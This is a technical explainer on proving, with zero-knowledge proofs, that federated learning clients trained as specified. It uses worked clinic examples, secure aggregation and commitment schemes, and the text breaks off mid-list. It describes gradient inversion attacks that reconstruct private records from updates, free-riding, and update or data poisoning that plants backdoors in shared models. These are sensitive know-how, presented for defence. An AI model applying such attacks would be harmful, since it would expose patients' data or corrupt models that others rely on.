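# Zero-knowledge proofs that federated learning clients trained as specified

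## Federated learning, and why a client's training cannot be seen

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. A phone maker can improve its keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type, and a group of hospitals can build a shared model of patient outcomes without pooling their records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which came out of work at Google, introduced the term. The parties that hold data are the clients, and the party that coordinates them is the server, or aggregator. In each round of training, the server sends out the current shared model, the clients train copies of it on their own data, and the server merges their results, called updates, into the next shared model.

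Clients agree beforehand on a training specification, which covers the architecture, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the step size, the number of steps and the handling of data. The server cannot see whether a client follows it, because the training runs on the client's own machines. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that "even verification of client-side work can be difficult". The server cannot inspect the data, because federated learning is meant to keep them private, and it often cannot inspect the updates either. Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible solution. The client sends its update with a mathematical certificate that it trained as specified, and the server checks the certificate without seeing the data or the update.

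### One round with three clinics

The standard method for a round is federated averaging, also from McMahan and colleagues. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms, all of which offer it.

Suppose three clinics want to use a patient's number of earlier admissions to predict how many days the patient will stay. Their model is linear, days = *w* × admissions + *b*, and starts at *w* = 1, *b* = 0. Clinic A has one patient, with 2 earlier admissions and a 3-day stay. Clinic B has two patients, one with 1 earlier admission and a 2-day stay, and one with 3 earlier admissions and a 5-day stay. Clinic C has one patient, with 3 earlier admissions and a 2-day stay. Under the specification, each clinic takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size 0.1.

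At clinic A the model predicts 2 days where the truth is 3, an error of −1. The gradient measures how fast the squared error changes as each parameter changes. Here it is 2 × error × admissions = −4 for *w*, and 2 × error = −2 for *b*. The clinic subtracts a tenth of each and arrives at *w* = 1.4, *b* = 0.2. Clinic B averages the gradients of its two patients, −7 and −3, and arrives at 1.7 and 0.3. Clinic C, whose patient went home sooner than predicted, ends at 0.4 and −0.2. The server then averages the three models, counting each clinic by its number of records:

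$$w = \frac{1(1.4) + 2(1.7) + 1(0.4)}{4} = 1.3, \qquad b = \frac{1(0.2) + 2(0.3) + 1(-0.2)}{4} = 0.15$$

In general, if client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records and ends the round with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, the next shared model is $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$. Real models have millions of parameters, and real clients usually take many steps on small batches before they report. Whole models are averaged so that clients can do this extra local work, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues.

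### What a server can read from an update

Clinic A sent only two numbers, but the server can use them to recover the patient's whole record. It knows the starting model and the step size, so it can calculate the gradients, −4 and −2. Their ratio, 2, is the patient's number of earlier admissions. Half of −2 is the error, −1, and since the model predicted 2 days, the patient stayed 3. Clinic B's records are better protected because its gradients combine two patients, and their ratio, 7/3, matches neither.

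A batch therefore gives the client's data some protection, and researchers have since debated how much. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that for a simple word model, the non-zero gradients show exactly which words a user has typed. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token from shared gradients. Attacks of this kind start from a guess at the data and adjust it until it would produce the observed gradient.

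*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses the ratio from clinic A instead. The attack applies to networks whose first layer is fully connected and made of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. If only one example in the batch switches a unit on, the ratio of that unit's two gradients is exactly that example. The attacker subtracts the example's contribution from the whole gradient, which may leave another unit with only one example, and repeats the process. A passive observer recovers 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack requires the client to share the gradient of a single step, as in the clinic example, rather than the result of many steps.

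In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found a much lower risk. They ran guess-and-adjust attacks against modern image networks and judged reconstruction improbable in up-to-date configurations, even from a single image. The two results are compatible, because none of the modern classifiers they tested starts with a fully connected ReLU layer. But they leave open whether their finding applies to other kinds of data, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data, which hospitals and banks hold in large amounts. Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers predicted readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that local model weights might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend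 the project. A client in that position has good reason to treat its update as private, even if reconstruction is unlikely for its particular network.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Federated averaging uses only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server does not need the individual updates. The secure aggregation protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets the server learn the sum and nothing else about any single update.

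The changes in *w*, multiplied by the number of records, are 0.4 for clinic A, 1.4 for B and −0.6 for C. The clinics turn these into whole numbers by counting in tenths, which gives 4, 14 and −6. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock, and numbers from 50 upwards stand for negatives, so −6 becomes 94. Each pair of clinics then privately agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. In this example, A and B draw 37, A and C draw 81, and B and C draw 58.

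| Clinic | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +37 +81 | 22 |
| B | 14 | −37 +58 | 35 |
| C | 94 | −81 −58 | 55 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 22, 35 and 55, gets 12 on the hundred-hour clock, and reads it as 1.2. It divides by the four records, a total it can get through another masked sum, and moves *w* from 1 to 1.3 as before. Clinic A's 22 is useless on its own because the random masks made every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. Real systems use a larger clock. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for example, wraps at 2<sup>32</sup>.

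Most of the engineering goes into handling clients that drop out. If clinic C loses its connection after A and B have added their masks, the masks they share with C don't cancel and remain in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its mask secrets into shares and give them to the other clients beforehand, so that if it drops out, enough of the remaining clients can reconstruct the missing masks. Each client also adds a second mask of its own. Without it, the server could declare a slow client lost, collect the shares and unmask that client's update when it arrived. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out, and with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters it makes each upload 1.73 times as large.

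The sum can still leak information, such as whether a given person's record was used in training. Operators therefore tend to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to obscure any one contribution. Many software packages lack secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues find it in only four of the nine industrial platforms they list, though several of the others offer different forms of encrypted computation.

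### Free-riding and poisoning

If clinic C skips the training, it can enter 0 instead of −6, apply the same masks and send 61 instead of 55. The server then computes *w* = 1.45 and cannot detect the change, because 61 looks as random as 55.

Free-riding is submitting an update without doing the training it should come from, usually to obtain the finished model or a reward. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) first described it as an attack in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. In the simplest form, described by Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, the client returns the shared model unchanged. A server that sees individual updates can catch that easily, so free-riders add noise or send back the difference between the last two shared models, which resembles a plausible update.

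Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, studied clients that train honestly for two rounds and then stop. On a task with handwritten digits, an existing detector scored about 0.2 against clients that replayed the last difference, where 1 means no missed cheats and no false alarms. Nakamura's detector averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. It compares each client's submission with the patterns a cheat would produce, so the server has to see every submission, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Nakamura also drops the weighting by number of records, because a server can hardly check the counts that clients report.

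A poisoning client contributes data or updates meant to damage the shared model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input later sets off. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates data poisoning, where attackers alter the training examples, from model-update poisoning, where attackers ignore the prescribed training and send whatever numbers serve their aim. If clinic C enters 30 instead of −6, it sends 91, and the shared *w* becomes 2.2. Changing the data for one of four patients moves the slope a long way, and the server again sees a random-looking number.

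The usual defences replace the average with a median or discard updates that lie far from the rest. Both need the individual updates, so Avent and colleagues describe privacy and robustness as in tension. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still reports this trade-off.

The risk of poisoning depends on who takes part. Chen and colleagues argue that the literature exaggerates it, since many experiments place a fixed share of attackers in every round. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. Random selection therefore offers some reassurance in a large population of phones, but none when the same eight hospitals take part in every round.

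### Commitments and Merkle trees

Before a client can prove anything about hidden data, it must fix the data with a commitment, or it could invent suitable records afterwards. A commitment usually relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output or work back from output to input. The clinic hashes a record together with a fresh random number and publishes the result. It cannot swap the record later, and the server cannot read it. Without the random number, the server could hash every plausible pair of admissions and days and look for a match.

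When there are many records, the clinic can build a Merkle tree. With four records, it hashes each record with its own random number to get $h_1$ to $h_4$. It then hashes $h_1$ and $h_2$ together into $h_{12}$, does the same with $h_3$ and $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and hashes those two into a single root, which it publishes. To show later that record 3 was in the set, the clinic reveals that record, its random number, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier recomputes $h_3$, then $h_{34}$, then the root, and checks that it matches the published one. Changing any record changes the root. For a million records, the clinic only has to reveal about twenty hashes along with the record and its random number.

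*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes a scheme in which each client periodically builds a Merkle tree over its records and stores the root on a blockchain, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. In a dispute, the server can check the data against the root. But the root only fixes which records the client holds, and the client may never have trained on them.

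### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the secret values that make it true, called the witness. A small protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr illustrates how this is possible.

Work with remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then run through eleven values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1) and start again. The prover has a secret exponent, 7, and has published 2<sup>7</sup> = 13. With numbers hundreds of digits long, going from exponent to power is quick, and the scheme rests on the assumption that going back is infeasible. To prove knowledge of the exponent:

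1. The prover picks a random exponent, say 4, and sends 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. The verifier answers with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 after removing multiples of 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 equals 16 × 13<sup>3</sup>, which also leaves remainder 8.

An honest prover always passes, because both sides of the check equal 2 raised to the power 4 + 3 × 7. This property is called completeness, and it means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol. Soundness means that a cheating prover fails, except with negligible probability. Someone who could answer two different challenges to the same opening number could subtract the answers and compute the secret, so a person without the secret can prepare for at most one challenge in eleven. With the larger numbers used in practice,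 the chance of guessing the challenge is negligible.

The remaining property, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Here, a verifier that picks its challenges at random could have written the whole exchange alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating an opening number that fits. Because anyone could fabricate the transcript this way, it reveals nothing about the 7.

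General-purpose systems extend this from one exponent to any computation that a programmer can write as additions and multiplications. For a clinic, the witness would be the patient records and the local parameters, and the statement would be, roughly, that training the shared model on the committed records produces this update. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three procedures. Key generation turns a description of the computation into a proving key and a verification key. The prover uses the proving key, the public inputs and the witness to produce a proof. The verifier uses the verification key and the public inputs to check the proof, then accepts or rejects it. Many of these systems need a trusted setup, because anyone who keeps the secret numbers used to generate the keys could forge proofs.

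A proof is succinct if it is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it covers. Avent and colleagues reported that state-of-the-art proofs in 2019 were hundreds of bytes long and took a few milliseconds to check, regardless of the size of the statement. Succinct proofs of this kind, called SNARKs, are also non-interactive, which means the prover sends a single message, typically using a hash of its own opening numbers in place of the verifier's challenge. This suits a server with many clients to check, but each client must train and then do far more work to prove that it trained. In most of the SNARKs that Avent and colleagues reviewed, this work grew faster than the computation itself. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues still judge proofs of training computationally demanding and rarely able to handle modern models.

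### Phones and hospitals

How much proving work a client can do therefore depends a good deal on what kind of client it is. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones and other small devices. Avent and colleagues put their number at up to ten billion, with perhaps 50 to 5,000 in any one round. Each phone will probably take part only once. It trains while charging on wi-fi, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out before they finish. A proof that took a phone several hours would often never arrive, and a client that takes part only once has little use for a commitment to build on in later rounds.

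In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and there are typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and they are almost always available and can take part in every round. They can also buy hardware. A hospital can commit to its records once and refer to that commitment for months, and it could wait overnight for a proof.

The best-known phone deployment of federated learning, Google's Android keyboard, has meanwhile moved training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted data and protected processors on the server side do the training. Phones in that system have no training to prove, so organisations are the more natural users of such proofs.

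Practitioners have shown little demand for such proofs. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work on cross-silo projects. Trust between the parties and fairness of contributions were among the many obstacles they described. The remedies proposed were mostly organisational: a central coordinator, legal contracts, and a rule that everyone bring a similar amount of data. Cryptography was mentioned for federations whose members do not trust each other. Contracts may well be enough among long-standing partners, but as Nakamura observes, they provide no technical check that the agreed training takes place. If a hospital stopped training in the third round, its partners could not see that it had breached the contract.

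## Deciding what the client must prove

Before a client can prove that it "trained as specified", the federation must turn that phrase into equations. Cryptographers call the result a relation. It lists the values everyone can see, the values only the client holds, and the conditions that connect them. The federation has some choice over which conditions to include. Each added condition rules out another way of cheating but usually increases the computation needed for the proof.

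### The full statement

Consider client $k$ in round $t$. The public values are:

- $S$, the training specification
- $t$ and $k$, the round number and the client's identity
- $w_t$, the shared model at the start of the round
- $c_D$, the client's commitment to its data
- $c_U$, the client's commitment to its update

The hidden values, which form the witness, are:

- $D$, the client's data
- $r$, the random choices in training, such as the order of the records
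- $w^k_{t+1}$, the client's new local parameters
- $s_D$ and $s_U$, the random numbers that went into the two commitments

The client must know hidden values that satisfy three equations:

$$c_D = \mathrm{Com}(D, s_D), \qquad w^k_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}_S(w_t, D, r), \qquad c_U = \mathrm{Com}(w^k_{t+1}, s_U)$$

Here Com is the commitment procedure and Train<sub>S</sub> runs the specification starting from the shared model. The outer equations require the commitments to match the data and the update, and the middle one requires the update to be the result of training on that data. For clinic A in the earlier example, $w_t$ is the pair (1, 0), $D$ is one patient with 2 admissions and a 3-day stay, and training gives (1.4, 0.2). If the clinic commits to any other pair as its update, it cannot produce a valid proof.

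The proof must depend on the round number and the client's identity, even though neither appears in the equations. Otherwise a client could reuse an old proof in a round that starts from the same model, or copy another client's commitments and proof and submit them as its own.

Federated averaging also needs each client's number of records, $n_k$, to weight its update, so a client that overstates $n_k$ gains influence even if it trains correctly. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a framework for writing a federation's rules as provable relations, includes the condition that $n_k$ equals the number of records in the committed data set. The server can then rely on a reported count it could not otherwise check, at least as a count of the records the client committed to.

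The client must prove that it knows data that match the commitment and satisfy the equations, because a proof that such data exist would show little. A commitment has a fixed length, so a great many data sets share it. Some of them would probably satisfy the equations for a false update too, although nobody could feasibly find one. George and colleagues require knowledge soundness, which means that a prover can succeed only if it holds a valid witness. Schnorr's protocol has this property.

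### Proof of training

The general definition of a zero-knowledge proof of training, or zkPoT, comes from Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They had a single model owner in mind, such as a lender that has to show how it trained its credit model without publishing the model or its customers' records. They treat training as a public function, model = *C*(data, rand). Since the random choices are an input, the function has exactly one output for given inputs, and there is only one correct model to prove. A proof of training then consists of three procedures:

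1. Commit takes the data and the randomness and returns a commitment $\sigma$.
2. Prove takes the same inputs and returns the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$.
3. Verify takes $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\pi$ and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

The procedures must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting any other model accepted, and zero knowledge means that the proof hides the model as well as the data. Garg and colleagues also require that, if training takes time $T$, the proof's size must grow more slowly than $T$ and the prover's work no faster than $T \log T$. The verifier's work may grow in proportion to $T$, so a proof under this definition need not be fast to check.

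A proof that the final model is accurate does not meet the definition of a proof of training. Garg and colleagues point out that some specifications are there to ensure fairness or differential privacy, and a good accuracy score cannot show that the owner followed them. They also distinguish proof of training from proof-of-learning, which is meant to show that someone did the computation that training requires. In a proof of training, the amount of computation doesn't matter as long as the model is the right one.

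The lender trains once from a known starting point, but a client in a federation starts each round from a new shared model, so the relation has to include $w_t$ and $t$. Garg and colleagues also assume that the prover generates the commitment to data and randomness honestly, which suspicious partners may not accept. Suppose clinic A commits to an invented patient with 2 admissions and a 2-day stay. The starting model predicts exactly 2 days, so the gradient is zero and honest training returns the shared model unchanged. The clinic could prove the full relation even though it contributed nothing.

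Randomness is easier to deal with because the verifier can supply it, as Garg and colleagues suggest, which keeps the client from searching for a convenient value.

### What stays hidden

Zero knowledge protects only the witness. The server still sees the specification, the shared model, the client's identity and, in the weighted version, the number of records. In their basic version, George and colleagues also make the update public and hide only the data. The proof then reveals nothing further, but the server can run the attacks from the previous section on the update. The relation above therefore contains a commitment to the update instead, which means the proof has to fit the secure aggregation protocol.

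### Four claims

Few systems prove the full relation. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems for verifiable federated learning and sorted what clients prove into four claims:

- **Data binding:** the data match a commitment or other reference that the client published earlier.
- **Local training correctness:** the update results from running the specification on data consistent with that reference, starting from the current shared model.
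- **Update admissibility:** the update meets stated limits, for example on its shape or overall size.
- **Uniqueness:** the evidence belongs to this round, so that nobody can reuse it in another.

Training correctness is the only claim that links the update to the data, but it does not establish where the data came from. Data binding alone implies nothing about the update. Rizzini and colleagues therefore combine the two to prove that the client ran the agreed training on its registered data, which is the guarantee most people have in mind.

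Training correctness implies admissibility only if the limits are part of the specification. If the specification tells clients to shrink any update above a certain size, a proof of training covers that step too. Admissibility never implies training correctness, because a client can pick numbers within the limits without training. Uniqueness can be combined with any of the other properties, and in the relation above it adds almost no overhead because the round number and the shared model are already among the public values.

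For each claim, the table lists the attack it addresses, how many of the 13 systems Rizzini and colleagues credit with the claim, and how easy they judge the claim to implement, where 5 is easiest. They describe the ease ratings as subjective.

| Claim | Attack | Systems | Ease | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | Use of unapproved data | 2 | 4 | Size of the data set |
| Training correctness | Model-update poisoning, free-riding | 6 | 1 | Epochs × data × model size |
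| Update admissibility | Some model-update poisoning | 5 | 3 | Size of the model |
| Uniqueness | Replay of old updates | 1 | 5 | Nothing (constant) |

Rizzini and colleagues list training correctness and admissibility together as protection against free-riding, but a limit on the size of updates does not stop the simplest free-rider. When clinic C enters 0 instead of its true update, it passes any size limit because 0 is the smallest possible update.

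Proving training correctness stops a client from sending arbitrary numbers, but the client can still poison the model through its data. In the earlier example, clinic C pushed the shared slope to 2.2 by entering 30. It could get the same 30 by changing its patient's stay from 2 days to 8 and then training as specified. An 8-day stay is plausible, and the proof would be valid.

Rizzini and colleagues credit six systems with training correctness, but only two of them, zkPPFL and Federify, use zero-knowledge proofs, and both handle very small models. Federify's is a naive Bayes classifier, which is little more than a table of frequencies. The other four rely on protected areas of a processor. Their counts for the easy claims are probably slightly too low. They credit two systems with data binding but elsewhere mark three as making data use verifiable, and they mention replay protections in two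 systems that they do not count under uniqueness. Even so, none of the 13 systems offers every guarantee, although the missing ones would often add little overhead.

### Who checks, and when

The server is the obvious verifier because it can check each proof during the round and exclude any client whose proof fails, before the bad update reaches the shared model. But whoever runs the server may be careless or favour one of the clients, so Rizzini and colleagues distinguish four classes of verifier: the server alone, the server together with the clients, an outside auditor, and the general public.

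An auditor usually arrives after training has finished, so somebody must have kept the proofs and each round's public values in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The proofs must also convince someone who was not there when the client made them. A transcript of Schnorr's interactive protocol can't do this, because anyone could have fabricated it. George and colleagues use non-interactive proofs, which avoid this problem, so that an auditor, who might be an internal auditor, a certification body or a supervisory authority, can repeat every check without access to any private data.

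Some systems restrict who can check. Rizzini and colleagues left out several schemes in which a trusted authority gives the participants secret parameters at the start, because a regulator without those parameters could verify nothing. Outsiders can rely on evidence from protected processors only if they trust the manufacturer and its signing keys. The timing of checks also matters, because an auditor who checks late may find a bad update from the third round after every later version of the model has been built on it. A federation needs to check updates during each round if it wants to keep bad ones out, but it can wait if it only wants to settle disputes.

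### What European law requires

Hospitals and banks in the European Union may have to show outsiders how they trained a model, even if they trust each other. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that control personal data to demonstrate compliance with its principles, which include using no more data than necessary and keeping it secure. Federated learning does not exempt them. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, published in June 2025 by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished models are anonymous.

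The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. George and colleagues list the ones that matter most for a federation: governance of the training data, automatic logs over the system's lifetime, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to data and model poisoning. A diagnostic model counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment.

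These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

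Neither law requires zero-knowledge proofs. George and colleagues match the legal duties with kinds of technical evidence, but they note that the provisions leave the means open and that a proof does not make a deployment lawful. For a federation under both laws, the appeal of a proof is that it can show how the training went without giving patient records to an auditor, which would undo much of the privacy that federated learning was supposed to provide. A regulator might not accept a cryptographic proof in place of ordinary records and inspections, so a federation would be wise to ask before adopting one.

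### Three hospitals choose their claims

Suppose a university hospital, a children's hospital and a county hospital train a model together using secure aggregation, and a contractor runs the server. Each hospital has a different worry.

The university hospital suspects the county hospital of free-riding, so it should ask for training correctness, the only claim that shows any training took place. It should also ask for uniqueness, so that the county hospital can't resubmit last month's update and proof. It needs data binding too, because the county hospital could otherwise invent new records each round to fit the current model, as clinic A could. If the county hospital has to register its data once, before the first round, invented records will soon stop fitting the shared model as it changes, and the hospital will have to train on them. It could still save effort by registering only a handful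 of records, so the proof should also cover the number of records. A hospital that registers thousands of invented records saves no computing, but it still gets the model without contributing real data.

The children's hospital worries about bad data, such as wrongly coded diagnoses or records of patients who refused consent. Data binding and training correctness together ensure that the county hospital trains on the data set it registered. They do not show that the records are genuine, which George and colleagues treat as a matter for data governance. Somebody has to inspect the records before the hospital commits to them, or the laboratory that produced a result could sign it digitally. The proofs then ensure that the hospital trains on the same records that the inspector saw. An admissibility limit would help to contain errors that the inspector missed. In the clinic example, the honest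 updates moved the slope by at most 0.7 and the poisoned one moved it by 3, so a limit of 1 would have stopped only the poisoned update.

The county hospital distrusts the contractor, which might lose an update, apply the wrong weights or send different models to different hospitals. Clients can't resolve this by proving anything about themselves. The server has to prove that it admitted the right updates and combined them correctly, and the hospitals need a shared record to confirm that they all received the same model. This is the best covered of the three worries, since ten of the 13 systems address correct aggregation. But a proof of aggregation covers only the recorded updates, and George and colleagues caution that it does not show that every submitted update was recorded. The county hospital should therefore post its commitment to a public log itself, so that the contractor cannot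 leave it out unnoticed.

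## Committing to the data, the batch order and the randomness

Before the first round, the county hospital has to register its data in a form that its later proofs can refer to.

### Registering a data set

1. The hospital encodes each record as a list of whole numbers, because most proof systems cannot handle fractions. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, scales each field to the range from −1 to 1 and stores it as a 16-bit number. The training specification has to fix the scale, or a 25 could mean 25 days in one round and 2.5 in the next.
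2. It hashes each record together with a fresh random number. The proof will have to repeat these hashes, so the hospital needs a hash function that is cheap to express in additions and multiplications. Poseidon is a common choice.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and obtains the root.
4. It posts the root and the number of records to the federation's log. In the model that Rizzini and colleagues propose, the log opens with the specification and the initial model. It then lists each round's submissions, the ones the server admitted, and the resulting model.

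When new patients arrive, the hospital can register a new root that applies from a stated round onwards.

In every round, the hospital then proves that the records in its batches belong to the tree with the registered root. In the earlier Merkle example, the clinic revealed record 3 along with its random number and two neighbouring hashes. Here the hospital keeps all of these in the witness and proves that hashing them together gives the registered root. The server learns neither the record nor its position in the tree. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a membership proof in every training step, so that no step can use undeclared data.

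*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) opens 32 rows from a Merkle tree of 1,024. Hashing accounts for most of the proof's almost 300,000 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof system checks. Sharma instead commits to whole columns of the data and marks the current batch with a hidden list of zeros and ones. This avoids the Merkle paths, but the work in each step grows with the size of the whole data set, however small the batch.

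### Withdrawn records

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital may have to prove that the patient's record is absent. This is awkward with an ordinary Merkle tree, because the hospital would have to show that none of the leaves holds the record. The usual solution is a tree with a place for every possible key, such as a patient number. With three-digit binary keys there are eight places, and the record of patient 101 is stored at the end of the path right, left, right. To remove the record, the hospital empties that place and registers the new root. It can then prove that the record is absent by showing that path 101 leads to an empty place.

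Sharma's tree is 128 levels deep, so it has far more places than anyone could store, but the hospital only needs to build the branches that hold records. The construction, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian call zero-knowledge sets, also hides the rest of the tree, so someone who checks that one patient is absent learns nothing about the others.

Together with the batch proofs, an empty place guarantees that no later batch uses the withdrawn record, but it does not remove what the shared model learned from the patient in earlier rounds. The guarantee also depends on the choice of key. If the key comes from the record's contents, a copy with one changed digit has a different key, and the check misses it. If the key is a patient number, somebody has to make sure that the hospital has not filed the same patient under two numbers.

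### Keeping old proofs out of new rounds

Rizzini and colleagues require each proof's public statement to include the system's public parameters, the specification, the previous shared model and a tag for the round. The tag is not used in the training arithmetic, so a non-interactive proof can include it in the hash that replaces the verifier's challenge.

In the Schnorr protocol example, the prover correctly answered the challenge 3 with the number 3. If a new tag changes the challenge to 8, the old answer fails, and only someone who knows the secret exponent can calculate a new one. The tag should identify the federation as well as the round, because a hospital might belong to two federations that start from the same model.

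### Making sure the records are genuine

A commitment stops a client from changing its data later, but it does not show that the data are genuine. Clinic A could commit to a record for its invented patient and still follow the protocol, so someone other than the client has to vouch for the records.

A digital signature can authenticate the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) suggests that a company prove that each training record has a signature that verifies under a single individual's public key. The zero-knowledge proof can include the signature check, so the verifier sees neither the record nor the signature. Someone still has to vouch that the keys belong to real people, because a hospital could invent a patient and generate a key for them. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) also assumes a trusted source that authenticates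 the data, and *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) gives this role to a trusted auditor.

Sharma's thesis deals with a related question, whether a trainer's records come from a particular owner's data set. A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit model on stolen customer records, but cannot show those records to an auditor without exposing its customers further. The bank publishes a commitment to its records in the kind of tree described above. The trainer commits to its own data before training and later proves that it ran gradient descent correctly. For each committed training record, the bank, rather than the trainer, then proves whether the record is in the bank's set. The auditor gets a list of the matches without seeing any raw data. Conversely, a federation could use the same design to reject any client whose data include records that an authority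 hasn't registered as approved.

Sharma tested the design on credit-card data from a Taiwanese bank, covering 30,000 clients with 23 fields each. When 5% to 100% of a trainer's 4,096 records came from the bank, the auditor identified every one. Sharma did not test forged proofs. A membership proof is about 20 KB per record, so checking all 30,000 would require roughly 600 MB of proofs. The proof for one training step on 256 records is another 80 KB and takes about 3 seconds to generate.

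Sharma acknowledges two gaps in the design. First, the bank and the trainer must arrive at the same key for the same record, so the commitments contain no fresh random number. Anyone can therefore test guesses about records with few possible values. Second, the trainer commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership check, and nothing ensures that the two commitments match. A dishonest trainer could train on stolen records and present harmless ones for the check. Sharma suggests closing this second gap with a proof that the two commitments match at a randomly chosen entry.

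Some data can be checked without a trusted party because they have to obey physical laws. In a water plant, the level of a tank changes by the inflow minus the outflow, and a pump that is switched off should pass no water. Nijsse and colleagues extract such rules from recordings of normal operation and require each plant to prove that its training data obey them:

1. The plant commits to 1,024 rows of sensor readings with a Merkle root.
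2. The server picks 32 rows at random. Since it picks them after the plant has committed, the plant cannot prepare only those rows.
3. The plant proves that the 32 rows belong to the root and that at most one of them breaks a rule.

The 806-byte proof took 12 seconds to make on an Apple M3 Pro computer and 290 milliseconds to check. In simulated draws, 98.5% of honest batches passed, and 99.8% of batches with replayed attack recordings failed.

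Attackers who know the rules do better because they can adjust the readings to fit. When they did, 38 of 60 malicious batches passed even the larger of two rule sets. The method also depends on what a plant measures. For a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the researchers found so few usable rules that every batch passed. Hospital records would probably be hard to check this way, because they follow few relations as exact as the balance of a water tank.

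Nijsse and colleagues also do not link the update to the committed readings, so a plant can pass the check with genuine data and train on different data.

### Why a client must not choose its own randomness

Training usually involves random choices, and a client that controls them can influence the result without breaking any other rule. Suppose clinic B, whose patients had 1 and 3 earlier admissions and stayed 2 and 5 days, trains on one patient at a time instead of both together. If it starts with the patient who stayed 2 days, it ends with *w* = 1.92 and *b* = 0.44. In the opposite order, it ends with *w* = 2.08 and *b* = 0.28. Both runs follow the specification. With thousands of records, there are an enormous number of possible orders, and if the clinic can also choose which records go into each batch, it can train on the same few every time. By choosing the seed, the number from which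 a program derives all its random choices, a client can bias even a correctly trained model.

The danger is most obvious with differential privacy noise. This noise makes a model less accurate, so a client has a reason to try many seeds and keep one that produces little noise.

The seed for the noise has to be beyond the client's control and unknown to the server. If the server supplied the seed, as Garg and colleagues suggest for training in general, it could calculate every client's noise and subtract it, even from a masked sum, which would defeat the purpose of the noise.

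Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, solve this with a joint seed:

1. The prover picks a random number *k* and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
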